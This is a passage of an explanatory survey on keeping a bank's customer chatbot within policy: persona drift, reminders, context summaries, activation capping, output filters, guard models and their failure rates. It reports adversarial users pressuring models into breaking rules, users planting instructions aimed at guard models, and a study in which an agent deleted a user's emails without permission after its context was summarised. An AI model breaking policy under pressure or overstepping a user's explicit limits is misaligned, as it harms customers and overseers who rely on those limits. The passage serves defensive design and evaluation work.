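Length alone doesn't explain all drift. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long working sessions with AI agents, mostly for coding. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded it. Models typically answered that they had no preferences when asked in a fresh chat, but some named Python after a long session.

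The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns. They asked each model the same questions after the session and after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. The researchers then subtracted the session score from the filler score, so a positive gap shows drift beyond any effect of length. Among the 22 models with complete measurements, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83.

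Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Its size is uncertain, since five judges disagreed even on whether the average gap was positive or negative. The gap also varied widely among newer models, with +1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The test covered the models' default manner, so the bank can't use it to judge how well an instructed voice would last.

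In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it answered in its default character and while it played many others, such as a bard or a ghost. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how close any reply was to the default character.

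In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their default when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The coding result doesn't contradict the drift in ContextEcho, because that study used far longer sessions and followed them with personal questions.

The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. If so, the bank's chatbot may recover when the widow returns to a practical question, but it is most likely to drift while she describes her distress. Test conversations should include bereavement and debt, as well as long exchanges about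 rates.

### Friendly conversations and determined users

A long conversation also gives a user more chances to push for a forbidden answer. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of extra turns and of pressure separately in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (PBSuite). They wrote 300 company policies for 30 industries, put each one in a system prompt and tested 1,100 rules. In one version, the user's only message asked for something forbidden. In another, the same kind of request followed two to four ordinary questions. In the third, a model played a user who tried to get the rule broken, adapting to each reply for up to seven turns.

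| Share of rules clearly broken | Single message | After a few ordinary turns | Under adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

A few friendly turns made a clear difference only for Llama 3.1 8B, while pressure made a large difference for every model. The last column exaggerates the contrast because it counts a rule as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. If all rules were equally easy to break and the attempts were independent, 25.1% and 84.4% would correspond to about 6% and 31% per attempt. Those rates are still far higher than the ones in the other two columns.

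These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The judge's agreement with people was only moderate (kappa 0.51), and the friendly conversations were too short to show what happens after 30 turns. The bank should still run separate tests for friendly and determined users, because a good result with friendly users doesn't reliably predict one with determined users.

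### Reminders

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions close to the latest message. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD. Judges scored the symptoms the models showed from 0 to 54, and a falling score meant the model was losing the character.

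| Text added during the conversation | Average score, start to end | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the system prompt | about 27 to 11 | 22–27% |
| Full character description | about 26 to 13 | 35–38% |
| Correction written for the latest replies | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

The software removed each addition after a single reply. With reminders on a fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points on average in the stretches without a reminder and hardly changed in the stretches with one. The bank would therefore do better to attach its rules to every customer message than to every eighth. Waiting until the judges detected drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, so the bank doesn't need a detector just to time its reminders.

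The tailored corrections worked best but took much more computation, because four judges scored 18 symptoms after every four turns and another model then wrote the correction. That model received the scores for the same 18 symptoms the study used to measure success, so the 87% may overstate the benefit for qualities that weren't scored. For the bank, a correction might read, "Your last two replies promised that things would be fine. Stay warm, but don't predict how her savings will do."

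A general reminder adds little overhead by comparison. If the six rules total 250 tokens, attaching them to the latest message lengthens each request by that amount. However, Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt more often lowered Llama 2's score on a general knowledge test, even as it improved obedience.

In ContextEcho, a single 78-token exchange restored the assistant manner in nearly all the models. But part of the exchange told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly gave it the answers to the test. On separate formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the model's character worked equally well, so some of the benefit may come just from interrupting the conversation.

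It is unclear whether drift eventually stops without reminders. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that served as the reference. They related the change in divergence from one turn to the next to its current level, $D_t$:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If $b$ is negative, the divergence tends to settle at $D^* = -a/b$, where the expected change is zero. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. But random variation in the measurements can also make $b$ negative, and Leins and colleagues' simulated students were still losing their character at turn 28, so the bank shouldn't count on drift levelling off.

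### Restarting and summarising

Starting a new chat removes the accumulated text and any drift it caused. However, the customer has to start again, which would be a poor way to treat somebody who has just explained that her husband died. The bank could reduce how much she has to repeat by passing a short note of the facts to the new chat, such as the account she asked about and how soon she needs the money.

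Automatic summaries work similarly. When a conversation nears the model's input limit, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. This doesn't reliably correct drift. Over 169 such summaries in ContextEcho, the average gap changed by only −0.03.

Summaries of the earlier conversation can also lose instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of 100 sessions it deleted emails afterwards without permission. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced this to 13. In a broader test, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after the summary preserved more than 90%.

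The bank's own rules are safe from this if the software doesn't summarize the system prompt. But a customer's request, such as "Don't open anything until I've spoken to my daughter," could disappear. Repeated summaries add to the risk, and OpenAI's Codex warns users that they can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Most bank chats are too short to need a summary.

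### Steering and capping

Activation steering changes the model's internal activity at every token, so it doesn't depend on an instruction far back in the text. *DIAL* (2026) tested a learned form of steering over ten turns and found that it preserved the intended quality better than a prompt given only once. When the researchers repeated the prompt at every turn, combining it with steering worked best.

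Steering is hard to adjust, however, because it changes nothing if it is too weak and makes the reply incoherent if it is too strong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three small models towards 150 qualities at many strengths. Only 11% to 23% of the attempts succeeded, though these averages include many badly chosen strengths. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were consistently the hardest to control, so steering would be a poor way to enforce the ban on exclamation marks.

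Capping is gentler because it acts only when the model has moved too far. Lu and colleagues used this formula:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity at one layer of the network, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along that axis. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged.

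Capping at several layers in two models led to nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's character, and it did not lower scores on four tests of ability. It also prevented harmful replies in example conversations that had drifted. But the axis represents the default character the developer gave the model, so capping could weaken a brand voice that differs from it. The bank could try to derive an axis from its own approved replies, but it would have to test that axis separately.

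Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, which a bank using a supplier's chat service doesn't normally have. Without it, the bank can only remind the model of its instructions or restart the conversation.

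## How output filters work

Drift in the model doesn't weaken an exact check on its replies. Code that searches for 12 names works the same way on the twentieth reply as on the first. Suppose the model gives this answer to the customer with £8,000 at Northgate:

> Good question! Our one-year account pays 4.1% today. That beats Northgate, so I'd move the whole £8,000 across.

The draft breaks rules 1, 2, 3 and 6 because it names a competitor, lacks the disclosure sentence, recommends what to do and contains an exclamation mark.

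### From draft to customer

The bank's software has to hold the draft until the checks finish. Many chat windows show a reply word by word as the model produces it. With that display, the customer could read "Northgate" before any check had finished. The bank could release the reply one checked sentence at a time, but some checks, such as the one for the disclosure sentence, need the whole reply.

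Baracaldo recommends separating rules from enforcement, an idea that comes from traditional access control. At the bank, one component would intercept every message, a second would decide whether it breaks a rule, and a third would store the rules. The first component must also intercept replies that the model rewrites after a failed check.

An exact check usually needs only the reply, but a guard model often needs the conversation too. For example, "Yes, that sounds sensible" is harmless on its own but breaks rule 3 if the customer has just asked whether to put half her savings in the share fund. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example, in which a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointments. A user asks for training slots before noon if a named member has a session on 15 August, and after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 a.m. and 10 a.m.,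 which reveals that the member has a session that day.

A guard that reads the conversation also reads the customer's messages, which could include instructions meant for the guard. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in the guard's system prompt and the conversation in a separate, marked section that the guard should treat only as evidence. The guard also assesses what the chatbot did, so a customer who types "Northgate" doesn't cause a breach.

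Once the checks have run, the software can take several actions:

| Action | How the bank could use it |
|---|---|
| Publish | Release a draft that passes every check |
| Replace or redact | Change "Northgate" to "your current bank" and the exclamation mark to a full stop |
| Insert | Add the disclosure sentence |
| Rewrite | Have a model remove the recommendation and keep the rest |
| Regenerate | Discard the draft and have the model answer again |
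| Send to a person | Pass the question to an adviser if several drafts fail |

Even simple edits need some care. If the software inserted the disclosure straight after the rate, "That beats Northgate" would no longer follow the figure it refers to. It is safer to add the sentence at the end:

> Good question. Our one-year account pays 4.1% today. That beats your current bank, so I'd move the whole £8,000 across. Rates can change before you open an account.

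This version follows rules 1, 2 and 6 but still tells the customer what to do. Ordinary code can't fix that, so a model has to rewrite the reply or generate a new one. The exact checks must then run again, because the new version could contain a competitor's name.

Regenerating adds little computation when most drafts pass. If a share $q$ of drafts fails and each attempt is independent, the model needs $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average. That is 1.25 attempts when one draft in five fails, but 10 when nine in ten do. The bank should therefore set a limit, perhaps three attempts, and send a fixed message or bring in a person if they all fail.

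### Exact checks for rules 1, 2 and 6

These short Python functions return `True` when a reply passes:

```python
import re

NAMES = ["Northgate"]  # plus the other 11 competitors
DISCLOSURE = "Rates can change before you open an account."

def rule_1(reply):
    return not any(re.search(rf"\b{re.escape(name)}\b", reply, re.I)
                   for name in NAMES)

def rule_2(reply):
    quotes_rate = re.search(r"%|per ?cent", reply, re.I)
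    return not quotes_rate or DISCLOSURE in reply

def rule_6(reply):
    own_text = reply.replace(DISCLOSURE, "").strip()
    sentences = re.split(r"(?<=[.!?])\s+", own_text)
    average = len(own_text.split()) / len(sentences)
    return "!" not in reply and average < 20
```

The first function ignores capitalization and matches each name only as a whole word. Searching for the letters alone could flag short names inside other words, such as a competitor called Lend in "calendar".

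The second function treats any percentage as a rate, so it requires the disclosure even in a reply that describes an account as "100% online". An unnecessary disclosure does far less harm than a missing one. The function catches "a little over four per cent" but misses "about double what you're getting now".

The third function splits the text only where a space follows the punctuation, so the point in 4.1 isn't treated as a full stop. It also leaves the disclosure out of the average. Otherwise a reply made of one 30-word sentence would pass once the software added the eight-word disclosure, because the average would fall to 19 words.

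If the software publishes a reply only when a check returns `True`, every published reply has the property that the check tests. This holds whatever the customer typed and however the model behaved, provided the code is correct and nothing changes the text afterwards. But the check tests only the characters in the reply, not their meaning. The second function can confirm that the disclosure is present, but not that 4.1% is today's rate.

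A template can guarantee more. The model could write a marker such as `[RATE]` where the figure belongs, and the software could replace it with the figure from the bank's records and add the disclosure. A check would reject any draft where the model wrote a percentage itself. The figure would always match the records, although the sentence around it could still describe the wrong account. For the most sensitive questions, the bank could have staff write complete replies and limit the model to choosing among them. Staff would have approved every word, but the model could still choose the wrong reply.

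### Blocking words while the model writes

Constrained decoding applies an exact check during generation by removing forbidden tokens before each draw. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of token $v$ is

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, "another" had a probability of 0.7 and "Northgate" 0.2. Removing "Northgate" leaves a total of 0.8, so the probability of "another" rises to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Constrained decoding in effect sets the name's score to minus infinity, which neither training nor prompting can do. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses that this guarantees what the model can produce, but not that the output will end properly or be correct.

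*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, notes that commercial services often let users ban tokens or lower their scores. However, a name may consist of several tokens. If the vocabulary splits "Northgate" into "North" and "gate", a ban on the first token also blocks "North Sea". A word can also have different tokens with and without a space before it, as *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) points out, so the ban must cover both forms.

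*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, so that it doesn't block acceptable words that begin the same way. It then backtracks to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. In tests with lists of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases, the method removed all of them without harming the writing. When the researchers banned first tokens instead, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. Backtracking made generation 69% to 96% slower, though a list of 12 names would trigger it far less often.

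The method suits style better than compliance. At all but its strictest setting, it is designed to let a phrase through when the model has no good alternative, such as when a user asks for an essay about tapestries. For rule 1, however, the bank needs a ban that holds even when the customer has just typed the name.

Even a filter that blocks every banned word can let through the same meaning in other words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Say It!* using Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain listed words. On 194 Italian cards, Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't include the listed words, and in 91.2% when it did. Blocking the listed words' tokens raised this to 98.5%, and nearly all the remaining failures used the target word, which the software hadn't blocked.

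A second version of the ban checked each word as the model completed it. When a model tried to guess the target word from the resulting descriptions, the target was among its top ten guesses 17.0% of the time, compared with 11.3% for descriptions written with the prompt alone. Conveying a word's meaning without using the word is the aim of Taboo, but for the bank it is the gap that rule 1 already leaves open.

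Blocking tokens also changes the balance among acceptable outputs. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The rule allows only 17: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Each should come up one time in 17. But the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the software allows only more 0s, so 00000 comes up half the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact correction would weight each token by the chance that it leads to an acceptable ending. Discarding failed drafts and generating new ones avoids the problem, because the acceptable replies keep their original proportions.

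Some researchers say constrained decoding makes models less accurate. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the drop to differences in prompts and output formats. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding in their tests of open models on maths and letter puzzles. But their proof that it does no harm assumes that the constraint permits the right answer. That assumption fails when a customer wants a letter addressed to Northgate, because the ban rules out the name.

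For rule 1, searching the finished reply gives the bank the same guarantee with fewer side effects, and it works with any supplier's model. Rule 2 requires words instead of forbidding them, which the survey describes as harder to do during generation. Since the disclosure is a fixed sentence, the bank's software can add it.

### Guard models

Rules 3, 4 and 5 need a guard model. Older guard models learn a fixed set of categories from labelled examples. Llama Guard, for example, has categories for violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice. Specialised advice overlaps with the bank's rule 3, but none of the categories covers a joke about an overdraft. When Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard 8B, another model of this kind, on conversations with company policies, it flagged only 2.25% of the violations. Its accuracy still reached 52% because it raised no false alarms and about half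 the conversations contained no violation.

The newer kind reads the organisation's policy each time it checks a message, so the bank can change a rule without retraining the guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that work this way and reason about the policy before giving a verdict. TechInformed reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It also reports OpenAI's caution that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that reasoning may take too much time and computing power to run on every message.

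Long policies are difficult even for strong models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models and guards, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

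The bank could make the task easier by running the guard three times, once each for rules 3, 4 and 5. Hoover and colleagues labelled their training data one rule at a time because general-purpose models judge single rules best. The three checks can run at the same time, so they need not triple the customer's wait. But if one rule creates an exception to another, the bank has to include both in the same check. The guard should also be a different model from the writer, since Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself.

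### Scores and thresholds

A guard's verdict starts as a pair of scores. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes the scores that the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token of its answer and turns them into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If "unsafe" scores 1.0 and "safe" scores 2.5, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.18. The software flags a reply when this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, so it would pass this reply at a threshold of 0.5 but flag it at 0.1. A lower threshold catches more breaches but also stops more acceptable replies.

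Developers often use a threshold of 0.5 by default, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two guard models had their highest F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at thresholds near 0.1. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses risk scores from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. An organisation with labelled examples can instead try many thresholds and keep the one that works best.

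The bank could also work from costs. Publishing a reply has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{breach}}$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. The two are equal at

$$\tau = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{breach}}}$$

If a personal recommendation harms the bank nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for rule 3 should be 0.1. A misplaced joke might do about as much harm as a false alarm, which would put the threshold for rule 5 at 0.5. The bank could also set two thresholds for a rule and have a person review replies that score between them.

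This calculation requires scores that match real frequencies, so that about 18% of replies scored 0.18 break the rule. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that gives only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard's scores differed from the real frequencies by 4.3 percentage points on average. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold had almost no effect. A bank that wants explanations from its guard may therefore have little control over how strict the guard is.

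### DynaGuard and the second attempt

DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and Capital One, is a family of guard models that can take a company's policy as input and explain violations of it. To build the training data, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand on subjects such as tone, discounts and false advertising. They used language models to help expand these to 5,000 rules, which they combined into 40,000 policies with simulated conversations. People checked 743 of the harder examples, and their labels agreed well with the dataset's (kappa 0.85). The researchers trained Qwen3 models on this data and an equal amount of ordinary safety data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

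They tested the guards on 543 separate, handcrafted examples, known as the DynaBench test set, and on six existing safety tests:

| F1 score | Company policies | Average of six safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard 8B, verdict only | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, before this training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard (fixed categories) | 20.9 | 80.0 |
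| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 13.1 | 72.1 |

Reasoning added little, so the bank could use the faster mode and ask for an explanation only when a reply fails. The type of rule mattered much more. DynaGuard was wrong on 53.4% of the examples that required counting and 60.7% of those with several clauses in one rule, but on only 1.4% of those with industry-specific policies. The counting errors are another reason to use code to check the sentence average in rule 6.

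The ranking also depends on the test. When Feng and colleagues retested DynaGuard 8B, its accuracy was 80.1% on DynaBench but 64.1% on their own test, which covers agents that use tools. Their 4B guard scored 71.8% on DynaBench and 89.3% on their own test. Each guard did better on the kind of data its developers had built, so the bank can't choose one from published scores alone.

DynaGuard's explanations can help the writer model correct its reply. The software sends the model the original rules, the explanation and a request to answer again with minimal changes. For the bank's draft, the explanation might be "The reply breaks rule 3 because it tells the customer to move all her savings, which is a personal recommendation." The model could then keep the rate and replace the last sentence with an offer to explain how the account works.

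Hoover and colleagues tested this loop on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions on, for example, format and length. Ministral 8B followed the instructions 57.3% of the time on its own and 63.8% of the time with DynaGuard. Three other guards did not improve its results. In the researchers' breakdown, Ministral failed on 232 prompts, DynaGuard caught 157 of these failures, and the second attempt corrected 32. DynaGuard also flagged 43 of the 309 replies that were already correct.

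The loop therefore failed mostly at the correction stage, which left four out of five flagged failures uncorrected. A stronger writer model would probably correct more of them. IFEval mostly tests instructions that code can check, so the result is only indirect evidence about a rule like "no personal recommendations". In any case, the bank should have the guard check the second attempt too, and withhold it if it still fails.

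For rule 1, the explanation should probably not repeat the competitor's name. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied cases in which a model used a word that its prompt had forbidden. In more than a quarter of them, mentioning the word had made the model more likely to use it. The study tested only one 7B model, but the instruction "write 'your current bank'" avoids the problem.

### Four filter designs at Uber

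A filter that reads every message also has to be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses on both the requests to its customer-facing agents and their final replies. The paper considers four designs. The first compares the embedding of a message with stored examples of allowed and forbidden messages. The second is a classifier fine-tuned on such examples. The third compares embeddings first and passes unclear cases to a language model. The fourth gives every message to a language model, along with a written description of what the agent may do.

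The researchers published ratings for these designs, not measurements:

| Design | Delay | Accuracy | Works for new agents | Effort to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding comparison | Shortest | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Short | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Embeddings, then language model | Short | High | High | High |
| Language model with written description | Short | High | High | Low |

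Uber chose the last design, mainly because staff can update a written description more easily than a collection of examples or a trained classifier. The researchers then tested five open models in this role on user requests. They wanted at least 90% of checks to take less than 100 milliseconds, which ruled out the commercial services they tried.

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
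|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3 8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

The chosen model approved the most attacks but turned away almost no legitimate users. It has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which keeps it fast. The guard's answer is a single token, and about 93% of its input is the same every time, so the software can process that part once and reuse the result. After further engineering, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding the network. A bank's chatbot may take seconds to write a reply, so the bank could probably use a slower and more careful guard.

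The wording of the description had a large effect on the guard's accuracy. On a test of requests and replies for four fictional assistants, accuracy was 85.7% with only a general description of the assistant, 93.2% with a list of what the assistant may do, and 95.9% after the researchers studied the errors and revised the list. With only a list of forbidden behaviour, accuracy was 71.2%, because the guard caught 14.5% of the messages that were harmless but outside the assistant's job. Using both lists gave 94.9% accuracy and raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

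The bank's six rules are mostly prohibitions, so it could try adding a list of permitted tasks, such as explaining products and quoting rates. But the test result may not apply to personal recommendations about savings, because the test measured whether a message belonged to an assistant's job, and such a recommendation is much closer to the bank's business than a poem or a medical question.

In production, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%, according to Pal and colleagues. Before Uber puts a new version into use, it runs the filter in "shadow mode", in which the filter classifies live messages but doesn't block any. The filter checks each message separately, so it would miss the problem with "Yes, that sounds sensible". The researchers plan to give it earlier messages as context.

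### Reviewing marketing copy against 460 requirements

The bank has only six rules for its chat, but its marketing emails might have to meet hundreds. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system developed at Capital One for such cases. It first selects the requirements that may apply to an email, then checks the email against each one. In the COPAL tests described earlier, a judge was much more accurate when it received only the points relevant to a question.

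The first stage uses embeddings to rank 460 requirements by their similarity to the email. After fine-tuning, the top 50 included 89% of the relevant requirements on average. Passing only those 50 to the second stage reduced the number of checks there by 89%. Without fine-tuning, the system needed the top 88 to include a similar share of the relevant requirements. A larger language model had decided which requirements were relevant, so these shares measure agreement with that model.

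For the second stage, the researchers had a model rewrite compliant emails so that each broke one requirement, with as few other changes as possible. The model then explained the violation, and a further check confirmed it. They reversed the process to produce corrected versions. The resulting compliant and non-compliant emails shared the same style, so a guard couldn't tell them apart by superficial features. The final test set contained 2,162 examples of each kind, so guessing would score 50%.

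They trained two small Llama models in several ways. The model with 1 billion weights never did much better than guessing. These are the results for the one with 3 billion:

| Training method | Writes reasons first | What the reward measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | – | 53.2% |
| Supervised | Yes | – | 52.2% |
| GRPO | No | Format and verdict | 51.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | Format and verdict | 54.7% |
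| GRPO | Yes | Format, verdict and reasons | 61.1% |
| GRPO | Yes | Format and reasons | 66.5% |

The reward for reasons measured how many words and phrases the model's explanation shared with a reference explanation. The best version received no direct reward for a correct verdict. Purpura and colleagues suspect that the explanation gives the model more to learn from than a single "true" or "false". The supervised model that wrote reasons was at a disadvantage because only 37% of its answers used the required format, and the researchers counted unreadable answers as "no violation".

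Even the best version is too inaccurate to approve or reject emails by itself. It caught 74% of the violations but, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged 41% of the compliant examples. The average email in the first-stage test had about ten relevant requirements, so a fully compliant one could trigger around four false alarms. A larger model would probably do better, and real emails may be easier or harder to check than synthetic ones.

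The researchers intend the system to work under human supervision. Its written reasons let a reviewer reject mistaken flags, but the reviewer would also have to look for violations the system missed. If the two stages make errors independently, together they find only about two-thirds of the violations.

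## How filters fail

A filter can let through a reply that breaks a rule or block one that doesn't. Exact checks make both mistakes because they compare characters, and guard models make both because they misclassify some replies. Other failures depend on what the bank sets the filter to look for, how much text it checks and when it runs.

### The meaning without the word

Suppose Northgate's adverts feature a talking badger. The bank's chatbot writes, "Moving your money from the badger people takes about a week." Customers would know this means Northgate, but the check for rule 1 lets the reply through because it contains none of the 12 names on the check's list.

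Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unbranding*, measured how often a brand stays recognisable without its name. They tested four open models on questions about 20 famous brands, and a judge looked for the brand's name and, separately, for cues such as a slogan, product or logo. One reply, for instance, didn't name Coca-Cola but described a contoured bottle with a red label and white script. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

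| Instruction to the model | Answers that name the brand | Answers with a recognisable cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 37.1% |
| Don't name the brand | 2.6% | 22.4% |
| Instruction found by automated search | 1.2% | 10.7% |

The plain instruction removed 95% of the naming but only 40% of the cues. A filter that only deletes names would leave all the cues in place. Many of the questions quoted a slogan or described a product, so a bank's customers would probably see fewer cues than this. However, these models were instructed to avoid the brand, and models without that instruction may produce more cues.

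For each brand, the automated search started from a list of identifying features, tried up to 96 instructions and kept the one that best hid the brand without worsening answers to unrelated questions. The search worked less well on Mistral 7B, where the plain instruction left slightly fewer cues than the optimised one, which also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 64% to 51%. The bank could borrow the simplest part of the method by adding its competitors' product names, slogans and mascots to both the prompt and the word list. It limited rule 1 to names because it will never list every cue.

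Formatting can hide even a listed name. If one competitor is called Harbour Trust, the bank's code searches for those two words with an ordinary space between them, so a line break or bold markup in the middle prevents a match. The code should therefore strip the formatting and turn every run of white space into a single space before it searches.

### The word without the meaning

A ban on the word "guaranteed" would block the sentence "Returns on share funds aren't guaranteed", even though rule 4 is meant to ensure that customers are told this. Names cause similar errors. If the bank has a branch at 12 Northgate Street, the automatic replacement for rule 1 will change the address to "12 your current bank Street".

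In a well-known filter failure in January 2025, Virgin Money's chatbot objected to the word "virgin", which is part of the bank's name. David Birch, a financial technology commentator, had asked it, "I have two ISAs with Virgin Money, how do I merge them?" (O'Donoghue, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot reprimands customer who used the word ‘virgin’*). ISAs are British tax-free savings accounts. The chatbot told him not to use words like that and threatened to end the chat. The bank apologised and removed the chatbot (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*).

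The Virgin Money incident is weaker evidence against word lists than it looks. The bank said there was "more at work than just single word exception" but didn't explain what. The chatbot was an older one with basic language processing, and it objected to the customer's message, not to a generated reply. The bank's newer chatbot, Redi, handled the same question without the error.

Guard models can also react to a word and miss its meaning. Zhang and colleagues examined the errors in their SafePyramid test and found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. A guard that makes this mistake might block "Some websites say you can't lose with share funds, but you can."

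The bank can find many innocent uses before launch by running its word list over several thousand messages its staff have already sent. Each match is either an innocent use or a breach by staff. The code can then ignore listed exceptions such as "Northgate Street". The innocent uses of a word like "guaranteed" are too varied to list, so that word is better left to a guard model.

### Why most alarms can be false

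Suppose the bank's chatbot writes 100,000 replies and 0.5% of them, or 500, break rule 3. A guard with 90% recall catches 450 and misses 50. If it also has a false-positive rate of 2%, it wrongly stops 1,990 of the 99,500 acceptable replies. Only 450 of its 2,440 alarms, or 18%, are correct.

With $\pi$ for the share of replies that break the rule, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

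$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When breaches are rare, the false-positive rate $F$ applies to nearly all replies and the recall $R$ to very few. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 18% to 20%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase precision to 82%, because the guard would wrongly stop only about 100 replies.

Each extra guard adds false alarms. If the bank runs separate guards for rules 3, 4 and 5, each with a false-positive rate of 2% and independent errors, together they stop 5.9% of acceptable replies. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) measures this combined rate, counting a harmless action as interrupted if any of 23 rules flags it. The bank should do the same, since the customer gets no answer whichever guard stops the reply.

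Better drafts also make the guard's alarms less reliable. If a new prompt cuts breaches from 500 to 50, the same guard catches 45 of them but still wrongly stops about 2,000 replies, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. The bank may then need to reconsider whether the guard is worth the disruption.

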